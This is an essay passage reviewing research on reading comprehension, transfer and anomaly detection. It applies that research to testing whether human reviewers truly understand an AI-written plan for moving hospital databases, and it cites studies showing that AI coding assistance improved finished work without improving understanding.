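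The programmers then had up to 30 minutes to modify the program, and the pattern reversed. On a second set of 20 questions, they made the fewest errors about data flow and function, and more about control flow. The extra time could explain part of the change, but the change was larger among programmers who had to think aloud as they worked, so Pennington attributed it more to the task than to the time.

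A reviewer who reads and approves an AI's plan is in the same position as these programmers before the modification. The reviewer has followed the steps but hasn't yet had to work out what they are for. This fits Spinellis's point that people have to understand code to change it but not to approve it. A question about purpose is therefore more likely to expose a gap than another question about sequence. State questions, such as "What does each database contain at noon on Sunday?", also call for caution, because Pennington's programmers were slowest to answer them.

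Pennington also asked the programmers in the second study to explain their answers. The better programmers got 25% of the yes/no answers wrong. When Pennington used the explanations to remove lucky guesses, their error rate rose to about 40%. A tester who asks only for "yes" or "no" could overestimate a reviewer's understanding by a similar amount.

These were old languages and small programs, and the programmers couldn't look anything up. More experienced readers may also connect what they read to its purpose more easily. Fix (1993) had expert and novice programmers study a program and answer questions meant to reveal how they represented it. The experts' answers showed that they had connected the code to the goals it served, while the novices' answers generally did not. A reviewer who knows the field may therefore need fewer questions about purpose than one who doesn't, though the tester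 can't know this before asking some.

### What explaining a text does to the answers

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) tested whether students understand a text better if they explain it to themselves as they read. They wrote questions that range from stated facts to inferences that depend on knowledge. They used a 101-sentence textbook passage about the human circulatory system. Like the hospital plan, the passage often described what a part did without giving its purpose, and it stated the function of only 11 of the 22 parts it discussed.

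The questions fell into four categories:

| Category | Example | What the answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | What does haemoglobin transport? | One sentence |
| Joined | Apart from valves, what moves blood up the body against gravity? | Two sentences, about veins running through muscles and about muscles squeezing them |
| Knowledge | Why does a hole in the septum make the body's oxygen supply less efficient? | Several sentences, plus the unstated purpose of the septum (the wall that keeps the two sides' blood apart) |
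| Health | How can venom that paralyses muscles kill someone bitten on the ankle? | An understanding of the whole system, applied to a medical case |

Fourteen eighth-grade students explained each sentence aloud after reading it. At 22 points, the experimenter also asked them what a part was for. Ten other students read the passage twice without prompts. Both groups took a test before reading and another at least a week later, with the text available. Chi and colleagues also compared the four students who produced many explanations (87 on average) with four who produced few (29 on average).

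The table gives the gains between the two tests, in percentage points:

| | Prompted | Unprompted | Many explanations | Few explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 32 | 22 | 38 | 27 |
| Knowledge and health questions only | 22.6 | 12.5 | 33 | 17 |

Chi and colleagues call the prompted group's advantage "even more dramatic" on the harder questions, which is right in relative terms, since the prompted students gained nearly twice as much on them as the unprompted students. But the gap is about ten points in both rows, so prompting seems to have helped about as much with the easier questions as with the harder ones. The comparison between students who explained a lot and those who explained little fits their claim better, because the gap there grows from 11 points to 16. However, it involves only eight students, who chose for themselves how much to explain.

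The students' descriptions of the circulation offer separate evidence. Chi and colleagues asked them to define terms and draw the blood's path through the body, and used both to reconstruct each student's model of the circulation. In the correct model, blood passes through the heart twice, once on its way to the lungs and once on its way to the rest of the body. After reading, 8 of the 14 prompted students had this model in full, as did 2 of the 9 unprompted students who hadn't started with it.

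The cause is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers tried to equalise study time, but the prompted students spent an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes on the text, against 1 hour and 6 minutes for the others. The questions about what each part was for also gave the prompted group practice in the kind of inference the test later required. *Eliciting explanations* (2016), a review of research on self-explanation, noted a growing number of studies in which prompting improved some aspects of learning and harmed others.

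Students could consult the text while answering the questions. Those who had explained a lot looked things up for an average of 2 of the 54 questions, and those who had explained little did so for 11. When Chi and colleagues excluded correct answers that students had looked up, the first group's gain fell only from 38 to 37 points, while the second group's fell from 27 to 15. A reviewer with the plan open can hide a weak working model in the same way, so a tester who allows this should at least record when the reviewer goes back to the plan.

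The students who explained a lot also linked more distant parts of the text. On average, they connected a sentence to one from a different topic 17 times, compared with 3 times for those who explained little. In the hospital plan, the arrow from step 1 to step 4 is a long-distance link that is easy to miss, because two steps about copying and counting come between the paper records and the instruction to type them in.

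About a quarter of the students' explanations were wrong, but this apparently didn't harm their learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation can help, because a later sentence may contradict it and prompt the reader to repair it. For example, a reviewer who thinks that step 5 makes a spare copy for the archive can notice the error when step 6 deletes the supposed archive. This usually works with a textbook because the text is correct, but a plan that contains a mistake may just as easily confirm a reviewer's wrong explanation.

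### Questions for long arguments

If an AI's plan has sixty steps instead of six, a tester can't ask about every connection between steps. Mathematics teachers have a similar problem with proofs. Every line may follow from the one before, yet a student may have no idea how the whole proof works. In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012) proposed seven kinds of understanding to test. Three concern individual statements: what a statement means, what its logical status is (such as an assumption or a conclusion), and how it follows from others. Four concern the proof as a whole: its main idea, its components, its method, and how it applies to a specific example.

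The same seven kinds suit a plan quite well:

| Kind of understanding | Question about the hospital plan |
|---|---|
| Meaning | What counts as a "new entry" in step 5? |
| Status | Does the plan assume that the counts match, or does it check? |
| Links between statements | What does step 4 need from step 1? |
| Main idea | In one sentence, how does the plan avoid losing records? |
| Components | Which steps carry out the move, and which provide a way back? |
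| Method | What general technique makes the switch reversible for two days? |
| Example | A nurse gives a dose at 23:30 on Friday. Where is its record at each stage until Monday noon? |

The record in the last question starts on paper, enters the new database some time after 06:00 on Saturday, reaches the old database through the copying back, and from Monday at 06:00 exists only in the new one. A reviewer has to use steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 to work this out, and no phrase in the plan states the answer. In a long plan, one question that traces a record, customer or payment from start to finish tests many links. Questions about components instead let the tester concentrate on the few places where one part of the plan hands over to another.

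Mejia-Ramos and colleagues also faced the problem of questions that students can answer by matching. One of their questions asked about the choice of a number M in a proof, and students might answer it by comparing symbols. The researchers suggested asking students to justify the choice, or giving them a bad choice of M and asking why the proof would then fail. For "Monday 06:00", the first remedy is to ask for the reason, and the second leads to what-if questions.

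Mathematicians they consulted mentioned two further signs of understanding that the research literature had not discussed: recognising where a proof stops being routine, and recognising why the obvious approach fails. Both are worth testing in a reviewer. For example, the obvious way to move a hospital database is to copy it while the wards keep using it. A reviewer who can explain what would go wrong understands why the hospital accepts eight hours of working on paper.

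AAAS's *Assessing the comprehension of mathematical proofs at the undergraduate level* describes a project that used this framework to develop tests the researchers consider valid and reliable. According to the grant summary on Grantome, they began with open-ended questions, which they tried in interviews with a small sample of mathematics students. The same order makes sense for plans, because interviews reveal which wrong answers readers give. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, argues that proof comprehension in the early undergraduate years is a single dimension, so the seven kinds of question may not correspond to seven abilities.

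### When a plausible statement feels like part of the text

An inference question is often a statement that the reviewer accepts or rejects. The answer depends on both how plausible the statement sounds and what the reviewer has understood. Schroeder, Richter and Hoever (2008) separated these influences in *Getting a picture that is both accurate and stable* by extending Schmalhofer and Glavanov's method.

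Seventy psychology students read two textbook chapters of roughly 4,000 words each, one on attraction between people and one on smoking. In each chapter, the researchers had weakened the argument of 30 sentences, for instance by swapping cause and effect so that children's attitudes to smoking caused their father to enjoy his cigarette. The students then saw paraphrases of sentences from the chapters, inferences from those sentences, and unrelated statements on the same subjects. They judged whether the text had explicitly mentioned each one, whether it matched the content of the text, and whether it was convincing.

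Pooled over both chapters, the "yes" answers to the first two questions were as follows:

| Statement | "Explicitly mentioned" | "Matches the text" |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible paraphrase | 65% | 86% |
| Implausible paraphrase | 62% | 72% |
| Plausible inference | 41% | 76% |
| Implausible inference | 32% | 51% |
| Unrelated statement | 7% | 26% |

Plausibility barely affected whether students remembered a paraphrased sentence, but it clearly affected whether they thought the statement matched the text. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that readers check new information against what they know and tend to keep implausible claims out of their situation model, even when they remember reading them.

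This complicates the marking of inference questions. A reviewer may reject the statement "Matching counts mean that it is safe to switch" because they haven't understood the purpose of step 3 in the plan, or because they understand it and disagree. To tell the two apart, a tester can ask "According to the plan, what is sufficient for the switch?" and then "Is it sufficient?"

Whether students thought a statement matched the text also affected how plausible they found it. They found 69% of the flawed statements convincing when they had just said that the statement matched the text, and 17% when they had said that it didn't. Some of this difference could come from a wish to give consistent answers, since students were always asked last whether a statement was convincing, but most of the effect remained when Schroeder and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical model. They suggest that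 once readers have built a claim into their mental model, they largely stop checking it and use it to judge other claims. A reviewer with a detailed working model of a plan may therefore be less inclined to doubt it, and good answers to inference questions don't show that the reviewer has examined the plan critically.

### Inferences made while reading and inferences made for the test

The main weakness of inference questions, which the dispute over the LISP results exposed, is that a reviewer may work out the answer only when asked. Researchers have tried to use response times to tell such answers from inferences that people made while reading, on the assumption that people retrieve a stored answer faster than they work out a new one. In Pennington's first study, after a correction for question length, programmers answered questions about operations fastest and questions about states slowest.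 Questions about function came in between but produced the most errors. Pennington concluded that the programmers had some information about function in memory and found the rest hard to work out when asked.

An experiment by Murray Singer and colleagues, described by Schroeder and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that readers infer causes as they read. People read that Dorothy poured water on a fire and that the fire went out. They were then faster to confirm that water extinguishes fire than people who had read about two events that merely followed each other. The first group had apparently just used this fact to connect the sentences. But this inference links two neighbouring sentences and requires only common knowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a ward manager would connect steps 1 and 4 of a database move.

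Response times are less informative when the differences are small or the procedure lets people think before the clock starts. Schroeder and colleagues found that students were 24 milliseconds faster at deciding whether a statement matched the text when the statement was plausible than when it was implausible. But the students had first read each statement and pressed a key once they understood it, so they could have made the inference before the timed question appeared. A reviewer's response times are even harder to interpret, because one person's times on a dozen questions vary for many reasons, including how fast they read.

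False recognition is another source of evidence. People who claim to have read something they could only have inferred may have made the inference while reading and stored it with the text. Zwaan and Radvansky describe an experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks in which people heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Later, people often "recognised" a version in which the fish swam beneath the log. They rarely made this mistake when the turtles had rested beside the log. The wording changed in the same way in both cases, but the scene stayed the same only when the turtles were on the log, because a fish that swims beneath them also swims beneath the log.

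The results of Schroeder and colleagues look similar. Students said that the text had explicitly mentioned 41% of the plausible inferences, compared with 7% of the unrelated statements. But students could have made these inferences during the test, by noticing that a statement followed from what they remembered and concluding that it must have been in the chapter. The unrelated statements also came from other texts, so students could reject many of them because the details were unfamiliar. False recognition fits the view that readers make inferences as they read, but it can't prove that they inferred any particular statement while reading.

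The most direct method is to ask people to report their thoughts as they read. Guindon, in *Inferences in Story Comprehension*, trained nine people to do this and gave them short texts that were deliberately hard to follow. They voiced about two-thirds of the inferences Guindon had predicted, which were mainly about characters' plans and goals and about familiar routines. So readers work out characters' purposes without being asked about them, at least when a text puzzles them and they know somebody is listening.

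These readers explained events only after reading about them, and they rarely offered more than one explanation. If reviewers read plans in the same way, they are more likely to ask what step 5 is for than to think ahead from step 6 to a fault that somebody discovers on Monday at 09:00. Evidence from nine people reading stories is weak support for a claim about plans, but a tester could reasonably give more weight to questions about consequences because of it.

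A tester could also have reviewers explain each step aloud as they read. This would reveal inferences as reviewers make them, but it would also prompt some that they wouldn't otherwise make. In the study by Chi and colleagues, students could name a part's function 73% of the time when the text hadn't stated it, but only after an experimenter had asked what the part was for. Prompting is a good way to improve a review, but it doesn't reliably show how reviewers behave without it.

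Whether the timing of an inference matters to the person approving a plan depends on when and why the test is given.

It matters very little if a reviewer makes an inference only when questioned, as long as the questions come before the decision. A reviewer who realises only then that the hospital will be unable to reverse the change from Monday morning can still reject the plan or ask for a later deletion. This is a strong reason to give the test before approval and to let reviewers change their minds after taking it.

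If the test is an audit of a past approval, correct answers on Tuesday don't show what the reviewer had in mind when they approved the plan on Friday, especially if they have since watched it run. Any comments the reviewer wrote before approving are better evidence. For example, "Can we keep the old database until Wednesday?" shows that they had connected steps 5 and 6 at the time.

The difference also matters if the hospital uses the test to decide how far to trust the same reviewer with the next fifty plans, when nobody will ask why each step is there. A question directs attention to the step that matters, and a reviewer who depends on that help will do worse without it. For that reviewer, the score on inference questions is closer to an upper limit on what they notice in ordinary work.

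## Transfer and what-if questions

A reviewer can sometimes answer an inference question with a remembered detail, such as the "Monday 06:00" in step 6. A what-if question prevents this by changing something in the plan. For example, if the copying back fails at noon on Saturday, nobody notices, and the wards return to the old database on Sunday at 15:00, what have they lost?

The reviewer has to start from the plan, change one thing and follow the consequences. The old database has everything from before Friday 22:00 and the entries from the first six hours on the new system, including any of Friday night's paper records typed in by noon. It has nothing from the 27 hours after that. Those entries are still in the new database, so the hospital has lost them for good only if nobody can read that database.

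Wrong answers to this question are informative too:

| Answer | What the reviewer probably thinks |
|---|---|
| "Nothing, because the plan copies entries back for 48 hours." | Remembers step 5, but hasn't applied the failure to it |
| "Nothing that matters. The archive has a gap." | Step 5 makes a spare copy |
| "Everything since Saturday at 06:00." | The copying back happens all at once, at the end |
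| "Everything since Saturday noon, permanently." | Going back to the old database destroys the new one |

All four reviewers could have given the same correct answer to "What does step 5 do?" Their mistakes appear only when they have to apply step 5 to a case the plan doesn't describe. Such questions are also hard to prepare for by memorising, because even a six-step plan can go wrong in dozens of ways.

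As with inference questions, a correct answer doesn't show that the reviewer would have thought of the failure unprompted.

### Prediction and repair

The question about Saturday noon requires a prediction. A repair question describes a condition that the plan can't meet, and the reviewer has to explain how to change the plan. For example, what must change if a second site uses the same old database and can't stop entries at 22:00 on Friday?

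To answer, a reviewer first has to predict the damage. Step 1 is there to make sure the copy includes all of the second site's records. Without it, some of them will exist only in the old database, which the hospital deletes on Monday.

Several repairs would work. The hospital could wait for a night when both sites can stop. The second site could instead keep working until shortly before 06:00, then stop for a few minutes while staff copy the overnight entries and compare the counts. The hospital could also leave the second site on the old database for another week, but it would then have to delay the deletion and give the two sites a way to see each other's entries.

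Prediction questions are easier to mark because they usually have one right answer. For a repair question, the marker needs a list of what any acceptable repair must preserve. Here, every record must reach the new database, the check must compare two numbers that have stopped changing, and the wards must still be able to go back. The answer "Start copying at midnight instead" fails the first two requirements unless the second site can stop at midnight.

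Answering repair questions also improves the reviewer's understanding. The programmers in Pennington's study understood the purpose of a program much better after they had modified it. A tester who wants to know what the reviewer understood from reading should therefore ask the prediction questions first.

A military commander's order usually includes a statement of intent, so that subordinates can depart from the plan when circumstances change and still pursue its goal. In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000), Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods examined how well this works. Company commanders received an order from their battalion commander and then faced events that the order didn't cover. Their responses matched the battalion commander's intent in only 34% of cases.

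That figure is low for trained officers, but it doesn't measure their comprehension alone. The order may have explained the intent badly, and two competent officers can choose different sensible responses to the same surprise. Likewise, a marker who accepts only the answer the plan's author would have given to a repair question will fail reviewers who understood the plan but found another solution. The hospital plan doesn't state any intent, so its reviewers have even less to work from than the officers had.

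### Learning a control panel with and without a model

The most detailed experiments on what a working model adds used a small control panel. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to operate a box with switches, buttons and indicator lights so that one of the lights flashed.

Half of the participants, the rote group, learned only the procedures. The other half first learned a story about how the device worked. In the story, the panel controlled the phasers, a kind of energy weapon, on the starship Enterprise. Power flowed through an energy booster into a main and a secondary accumulator. A selector connected one accumulator to the phaser bank, and a button fired the phasers. The story was fiction, but it correctly described how the switches and lights depended on one another.

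Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. The model group took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, and the rote group took 270. Over three later tests, one of them a week afterwards, the model group responded correctly 80% of the time and the rote group 67%. However, people spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the model, more than the 760 or so seconds it saved them on the procedures.

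To test transfer separately from memory for the procedures, Kieras and Bovair put unnecessary steps into four of the malfunction procedures. For example, when the energy booster failed, its light stayed off, but people still learned to set the selector and press the firing button before reporting a fault. Anyone who knows that all the power passes through the booster can see that pressing the button is pointless.

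On the second test, the researchers asked people to shorten the procedures if they could. The model group found many of the shortcuts and still responded correctly about 80% of the time. The rote group found few, and its accuracy fell from 70% to about 60%, apparently because they confused themselves when they tried to vary what they had memorised. A week later, without any reminder, the model group took available shortcuts 48% of the time, and the rote group 16%.

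A second experiment tested transfer more directly. Ten new people, five of whom had learned the model, had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. All five in the model group began with the main accumulator, which takes at least 7 actions, and they needed 7.4 on average. Four of the five in the rote group began with the secondary accumulator, which takes only 5, and they needed 26. When the device malfunctioned, the groups compared as follows:

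| Average number of actions per malfunction | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 9.2 | 23.1 |
| Second run | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| Third run | (most had stopped) | 8.2 |

By the end, the groups were equally efficient. People without a model had found the right procedures by trial and error, so a test at that point would not have shown the difference. A transfer question therefore works only if the case is new to the reviewer. If the hospital reuses its question about Saturday noon for every database move, reviewers will soon memorize the answer. Trial and error also does much more harm in a hospital than on a laboratory panel.

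The model didn't help with everything. In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers wouldn't fire. The accumulator was therefore working and the phaser bank had failed. Switching to the secondary accumulator was pointless because it fed the same bank, but about 80% of the model group and about 90% of the rote group tried it anyway. Kieras and Bovair think people had merged the procedures into a simple rule of trying the other accumulator before giving up. People with a good model can still fall back on a habit, and a tester learns this only by asking about a case where the habit gives the wrong answer.

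The model also caused an error. People in the model group were much more likely to conclude, without having pressed the button, that the device couldn't fire. A reviewer with a detailed picture of a plan may be similarly quick to say that something can't happen.

Kieras's follow-up report, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, concluded that a device model helps because it lets people infer the exact procedures, and that information about the device's overall function and the principles behind it was not important. If this holds for plans, a reviewer who knows which step sends which records where can predict the effects of a failure without knowing much about database theory. Repairing a plan probably takes more, because the reviewer has to know what each step was protecting.

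### Near and far transfer

A malfunction on the same control panel is a case of near transfer, in which people apply what they learned to a new case that closely resembles the original. In far transfer, the new case has little in common with the original except a general idea. Most cases lie somewhere in between:

1. The copying back fails on Saturday at noon.
2. A second site can't stop entries at 22:00.
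3. The hospital wants to move its laboratory results in the same way.
4. A city wants to replace its water pumping station without interrupting the supply.

Answering the first question requires the details of the hospital plan, but by the fourth they hardly matter. Someone who has never seen the plan could suggest running both pumping stations side by side for a while, and a reviewer who understands the plan perfectly might miss the analogy.

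Near transfer therefore tests the reviewer's model of this plan, while far transfer mainly tests general skill. Before an approval, the hospital needs to know whether the reviewer understands the plan it is about to run, so near transfer should make up most or all of the test. Far transfer is more useful in a training course, which aims to make reviewers better at judging plans in general.

An experiment with chess grandmasters falls between the two. The planner was AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero and kept those that were new relative to human play and that another AI could learn from examples. They then tested whether four grandmasters could learn them too.

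In the study, the four grandmasters first solved chess positions without help. They then studied positions together with the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the final positions than on the first ones. They could not have solved the new positions just by recalling the moves they had studied, so the improvement is evidence that they had learned something more general.

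The study by Schut and colleagues is fairly weak evidence about what caused the players' gain. The researchers compared four players' scores with their own earlier scores, so practice with this kind of puzzle could account for some of the gain. They also counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's choice, so a player could score well by learning to expect a certain kind of move without knowing why it works.

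In chess, AlphaZero's choice is a sensible answer key because the program is so strong. But reviewers check an AI's plan for a hospital to catch the AI's mistakes, so the answer key for a transfer question about the plan should come from what would happen to the hospital's records. A reviewer who can predict what the AI would do next has learned something about the AI, but may share its errors.

### Freezing a simulation

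One way to get such an answer key is to run the plan in a simulator and stop it. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, developed this method, called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, to measure what pilots know about their situation during a flight. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) describes it.

The experimenter freezes a flight simulation at a moment the pilot can't foresee and blanks the displays. The pilot then answers questions at three levels: what is there (such as the position of another aircraft), what it means (such as whether that aircraft is a threat), and what will happen next. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record, and the flight resumes.

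The blank displays stop pilots from looking up the answer, and the unannounced timing makes it hard to prepare one. The usual objections are that the interruption may disturb the task and that the method relies on memory, so a pilot who knows where to look for information gets no credit for it. Endsley found that the stops had no measurable effect on pilots' performance, which answers only the first objection.

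The hospital could do something similar if it rehearsed the move on copies of its databases. The tester would stop the rehearsal at the point that stands for noon on Sunday, hide the plan and the screens, and ask:

- Which databases contain a dose that a nurse recorded at 11:00?
- If the new database stopped working now, what would a nurse who opened the old one be missing?
- What will happen at 06:00 on Monday if nobody intervenes?

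The rehearsal then continues and shows the answers. This is its main advantage over a written what-if test, where the tester has to work out the answer key and may get it wrong. The tester can also switch off the copying back during the rehearsal, ask the reviewer what will happen, and let them see the result.

A reviewer who watches a rehearsal learns from it, so their score measures what they know after both reading the plan and watching it run. Most reviewers will know less than that when they approve a plan. If a rehearsal is impossible, the tester can go through a written timeline, stop at an unannounced hour and ask the same questions, but the scoring is then only as reliable as the tester's understanding of the plan.

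### Finishing a task with AI help

Building a new feature used to be a kind of transfer test, because programmers had to understand an unfamiliar system before they could add to it. This is no longer the case when an AI assistant can write the feature.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) assessed both the features people built and their understanding of the code. Fifteen graduate students each added two similar features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, the first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and the second with it. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the code. Two were prediction questions about how the application would behave if somebody removed a particular block of code.

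With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests, up from 4.2, and finished the first part of the feature in half the time. Their comprehension scores didn't improve. They averaged 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension. Another passed nine and got no points on the prediction questions.

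With 15 students, the study could have missed a real gain or loss in comprehension. Everyone also worked without Copilot first, so by the second feature they knew the application better, though they may also have been more tired. The study firmly supports only the narrower claim that the finished work improved greatly while understanding did not detectably improve.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 52 programmers worked on two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

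Everybody in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time. But the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people who worked without AI had run into more errors of their own and had to fix them.

Within the AI group, four people who asked for the code and pasted it in scored 39% on average. Two others also had the AI write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are far too small for a precise comparison, but they show how little the finished work can reveal about understanding, since the two approaches looked nearly the same from the outside.

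The third study included a real transfer task. In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had 21 computer science students add user registration to a web shop. Eleven could use ChatGPT, and the other ten only ordinary web searches and documentation. Everyone then had to add a login function without AI or the web. This function had a similar structure but couldn't be copied from the first solution.

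| Study | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Automated tests passed | 7.2 of 13 | 4.2 of 13 |
| | Comprehension score | 48% | 52% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| | Quiz without AI | 50% | 67% |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | Finished the first task | 6 of 11 | 4 of 10 |
| | Finished the transfer task, no AI for anyone | 1 of 11 | 2 of 10 |

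In every study, the AI group looked at least as good as the other group until they lost the AI or had to answer questions about the code. In the last row, ten people finished the first task but only three finished both, so success on the first task was a poor guide to success on the second. These small numbers don't show that AI harmed transfer, because almost nobody in either group succeeded at it.

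The assistants in the last two experiments ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and people had to ask for code in a chat window. Today's coding agents make the changes themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect people who use agents to learn even less, because they no longer have to think about how to phrase each request. A later experiment by Balepur and colleagues offers some support for this. People who had built a web application with a coding agent had no advantage when they had to extend it unaided.

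If people who wrote the prompts, pasted in the code and ran the tests could finish without understanding the result, a reviewer's smooth approval is no better evidence that the reviewer understands the plan. When a reviewer answers what-if questions with an AI assistant open, the test measures what the reviewer and the assistant can work out together. That might be enough if the reviewer will always have the assistant, but it isn't an independent check on an AI's plan.

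### How transfer questions go wrong

**General expertise can be enough to answer a what-if question.** A database engineer who has never seen the hospital plan can correctly say that if copying between two databases stops unnoticed, the second one falls behind. A correct answer to that question is therefore no evidence that someone has read the plan.

The remedy is to ask questions whose answers depend on the plan's particulars. Answering "Which entries are missing at 15:00 on Sunday?" requires knowing the times in the plan. Questions about a point where the plan departs from normal practice are even better. Many engineers would expect a hospital to keep its old database for weeks after a move. Asked "A serious fault appears on Tuesday. What can the wards go back to?", an engineer who relies on habit will say the old database, while one who has understood the plan will say that it no longer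 exists. Alakmeh and colleagues used a similar idea in their multiple-choice questions, which included plausible wrong statements to catch people who were guessing from how such systems generally work.

A what-if question can be too easy. A reviewer can answer "What if step 2 fails?" with "then the records don't get copied," which only negates the step. A useful question makes the reviewer follow the failure through at least one more step, such as "If step 2 silently skips every record with a missing date of birth, what will step 3 show?" The counts won't match, but the plan has no instructions for a mismatch, so the reviewer can't assume that staff will delay the switch.

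Kieras and Bovair's results show that an easy case can reveal little about understanding. A week after training, 95% of the rote group and 99% of the model group could carry out the first normal procedure. The groups differed more on some of the malfunctions. A tester can check a draft question by writing down how a reviewer with a plausible wrong model would answer it. If that answer is correct, the question needs to be about a different failure.

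A question can also become easy because another question hints at its answer. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, participants scrolled back and forth through the quiz and found such hints. The researchers then split the quiz into pages whose questions didn't help with each other. What-if questions give away a lot of information. A reviewer who reads "the wards return to the old database on Sunday" learns what step 5 is for, so any question about the purpose of step 5 has to come earlier, on a page the reviewer can't go back to.

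**The reviewer may understand the plan but lack a skill that the question requires.** Shen and Tamkin also had this problem in another pilot, where only 60% of the people without AI finished the tasks, compared with 90% of those with it. Screen recordings showed that several participants had struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio. The researchers added syntax hints before the main experiment so that it would measure what they intended.

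The study by Alakmeh and colleagues has the clearest example. They sorted participants into three groups by how much they relied on AI:

| Group | People | Comprehension score (0 to 1) | Finished the transfer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AI lead, or were lost without it | 8 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Understood and planned, but struggled to write the code | 10 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Managed on their own | 3 | 0.73 | 3 |

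The second and third groups understood the system about equally well. Most people in the second group drew accurate diagrams of it and answered questions about it well. They got stuck on details such as how to handle delayed responses from the server, and one had a login working but ran out of time on the access tokens.

The researchers formed these groups after the fact, partly by who had finished the tasks, so it's partly by definition that only the self-sufficient group succeeded. The session also lasted two and a half hours at most, and people who were slow on the first task may have had little time for the second. Even so, ten people understood the system well but didn't finish. If the transfer task had been the only test of comprehension, they would have looked the same as the eight who were lost.

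A ward manager could be in the same position with the repair question about the second site. The manager may see immediately that the overnight entries will be missing on Saturday morning, but have no idea how to run a second copy. To avoid mistaking this for poor comprehension, the tester can split the question, asking first what goes wrong if the second site keeps entering records and then how to change the plan. Alternatively, the tester can offer three possible repairs and ask which would work and why the others would fail.

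How much a failed repair should count depends on the reviewer's job. A reviewer who only has to approve or reject the plan needs to predict the damage, but can leave the repair to others. One who will be on duty that weekend, with the authority to change the plan at 03:00, also needs to be able to repair it.

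## Detecting contradictions, missing steps and planted errors

In an anomaly item, the tester alters the plan, hands it over without comment and sees whether the reviewer objects. Unlike inference and what-if questions, this gives the reviewer no hint about which step matters.

One version of the hospital plan deletes the old database on Sunday at 06:00, although step 5 requires staff to copy new entries into it until Monday morning. A reviewer who imagines the weekend hour by hour will notice that staff have nothing to copy into after the deletion, but one who reads the six steps one at a time will miss this because each step is reasonable on its own.

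### How a new statement clashes with an old one

Readers notice an anomaly when new information doesn't fit the model they have in mind at that moment. A reviewer who reaches the deletion in step 6 can see that it conflicts with step 5 only if they have in mind that the copying in step 5 continues until Monday. If they remember only that step 5 involved the old database, they can add the deletion as one more fact about that database and read on.

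Psychologists call this checking "validation". According to *Validation in Reading Comprehension*, a review of the research, readers start to validate new information immediately and routinely, without any deliberate strategy. Even so, competent readers don't catch most errors. *Validation of illustrated texts* notes that people read inconsistent information more slowly, which suggests that they register the problem, but often fail to become aware of it. A reviewer might pause at the word "Sunday" and still approve the plan.

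*Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023) reports two experiments that show how large the gap can be between remembering a story and noticing contradictions in it. In one, people were asked to judge whether particular sentences in stories were consistent with what came before, and they missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In the other, the researchers turned the same sentences into explicit questions, and people did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. So the people who missed the inconsistencies probably remembered the relevant facts but failed to use them.

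Children show the same pattern. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, even 12-year-olds judged many essays with seemingly obvious contradictions to be comprehensible, although they could recall the information when asked and were capable of the necessary inferences.

A reviewer who misses the Sunday deletion may therefore still correctly answer "Until when does the hospital copy entries back?" To find out why a reviewer missed an anomaly, a tester can ask such questions after the reviewer has made a decision. A reviewer who answers "Monday at 06:00" had the facts but didn't compare them, while one who has no idea probably lacked that part of the working model.

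### Missing a contradiction and feeling sure

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982, *The illusion of knowing*) gave 94 psychology students three short expository texts each. Two of the texts contained a contradiction, always between the last two sentences. The researchers told the students that the texts could contain contradictions, asked them to search for any, and showed them two examples in a practice text. The students could reread as much as they liked. To get credit, they had to write down the numbers of the conflicting sentences and explain the conflict. They also rated how well they had understood each text, from 1 to 4.

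In a text about politics and the media, for example, one sentence reported "frequent fluctuations in candidate preference", and the next explained why voters' opinions were stable.

Glenberg and colleagues had half of the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, while the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. They also varied the wording of the contradictory information, presenting it either as something the reader already knew ("this stability in the opinions of the electorate") or as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions").

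| Length of text | Contradictory information worded as | Students who found it | Students who missed it but rated their understanding 3 or 4 | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | already known | 42 of 47 | 3 | 2.3 |
| One paragraph | new | 32 of 47 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Three paragraphs | already known | 30 of 47 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Three paragraphs | new | 18 of 47 | 24 | 0.6 |

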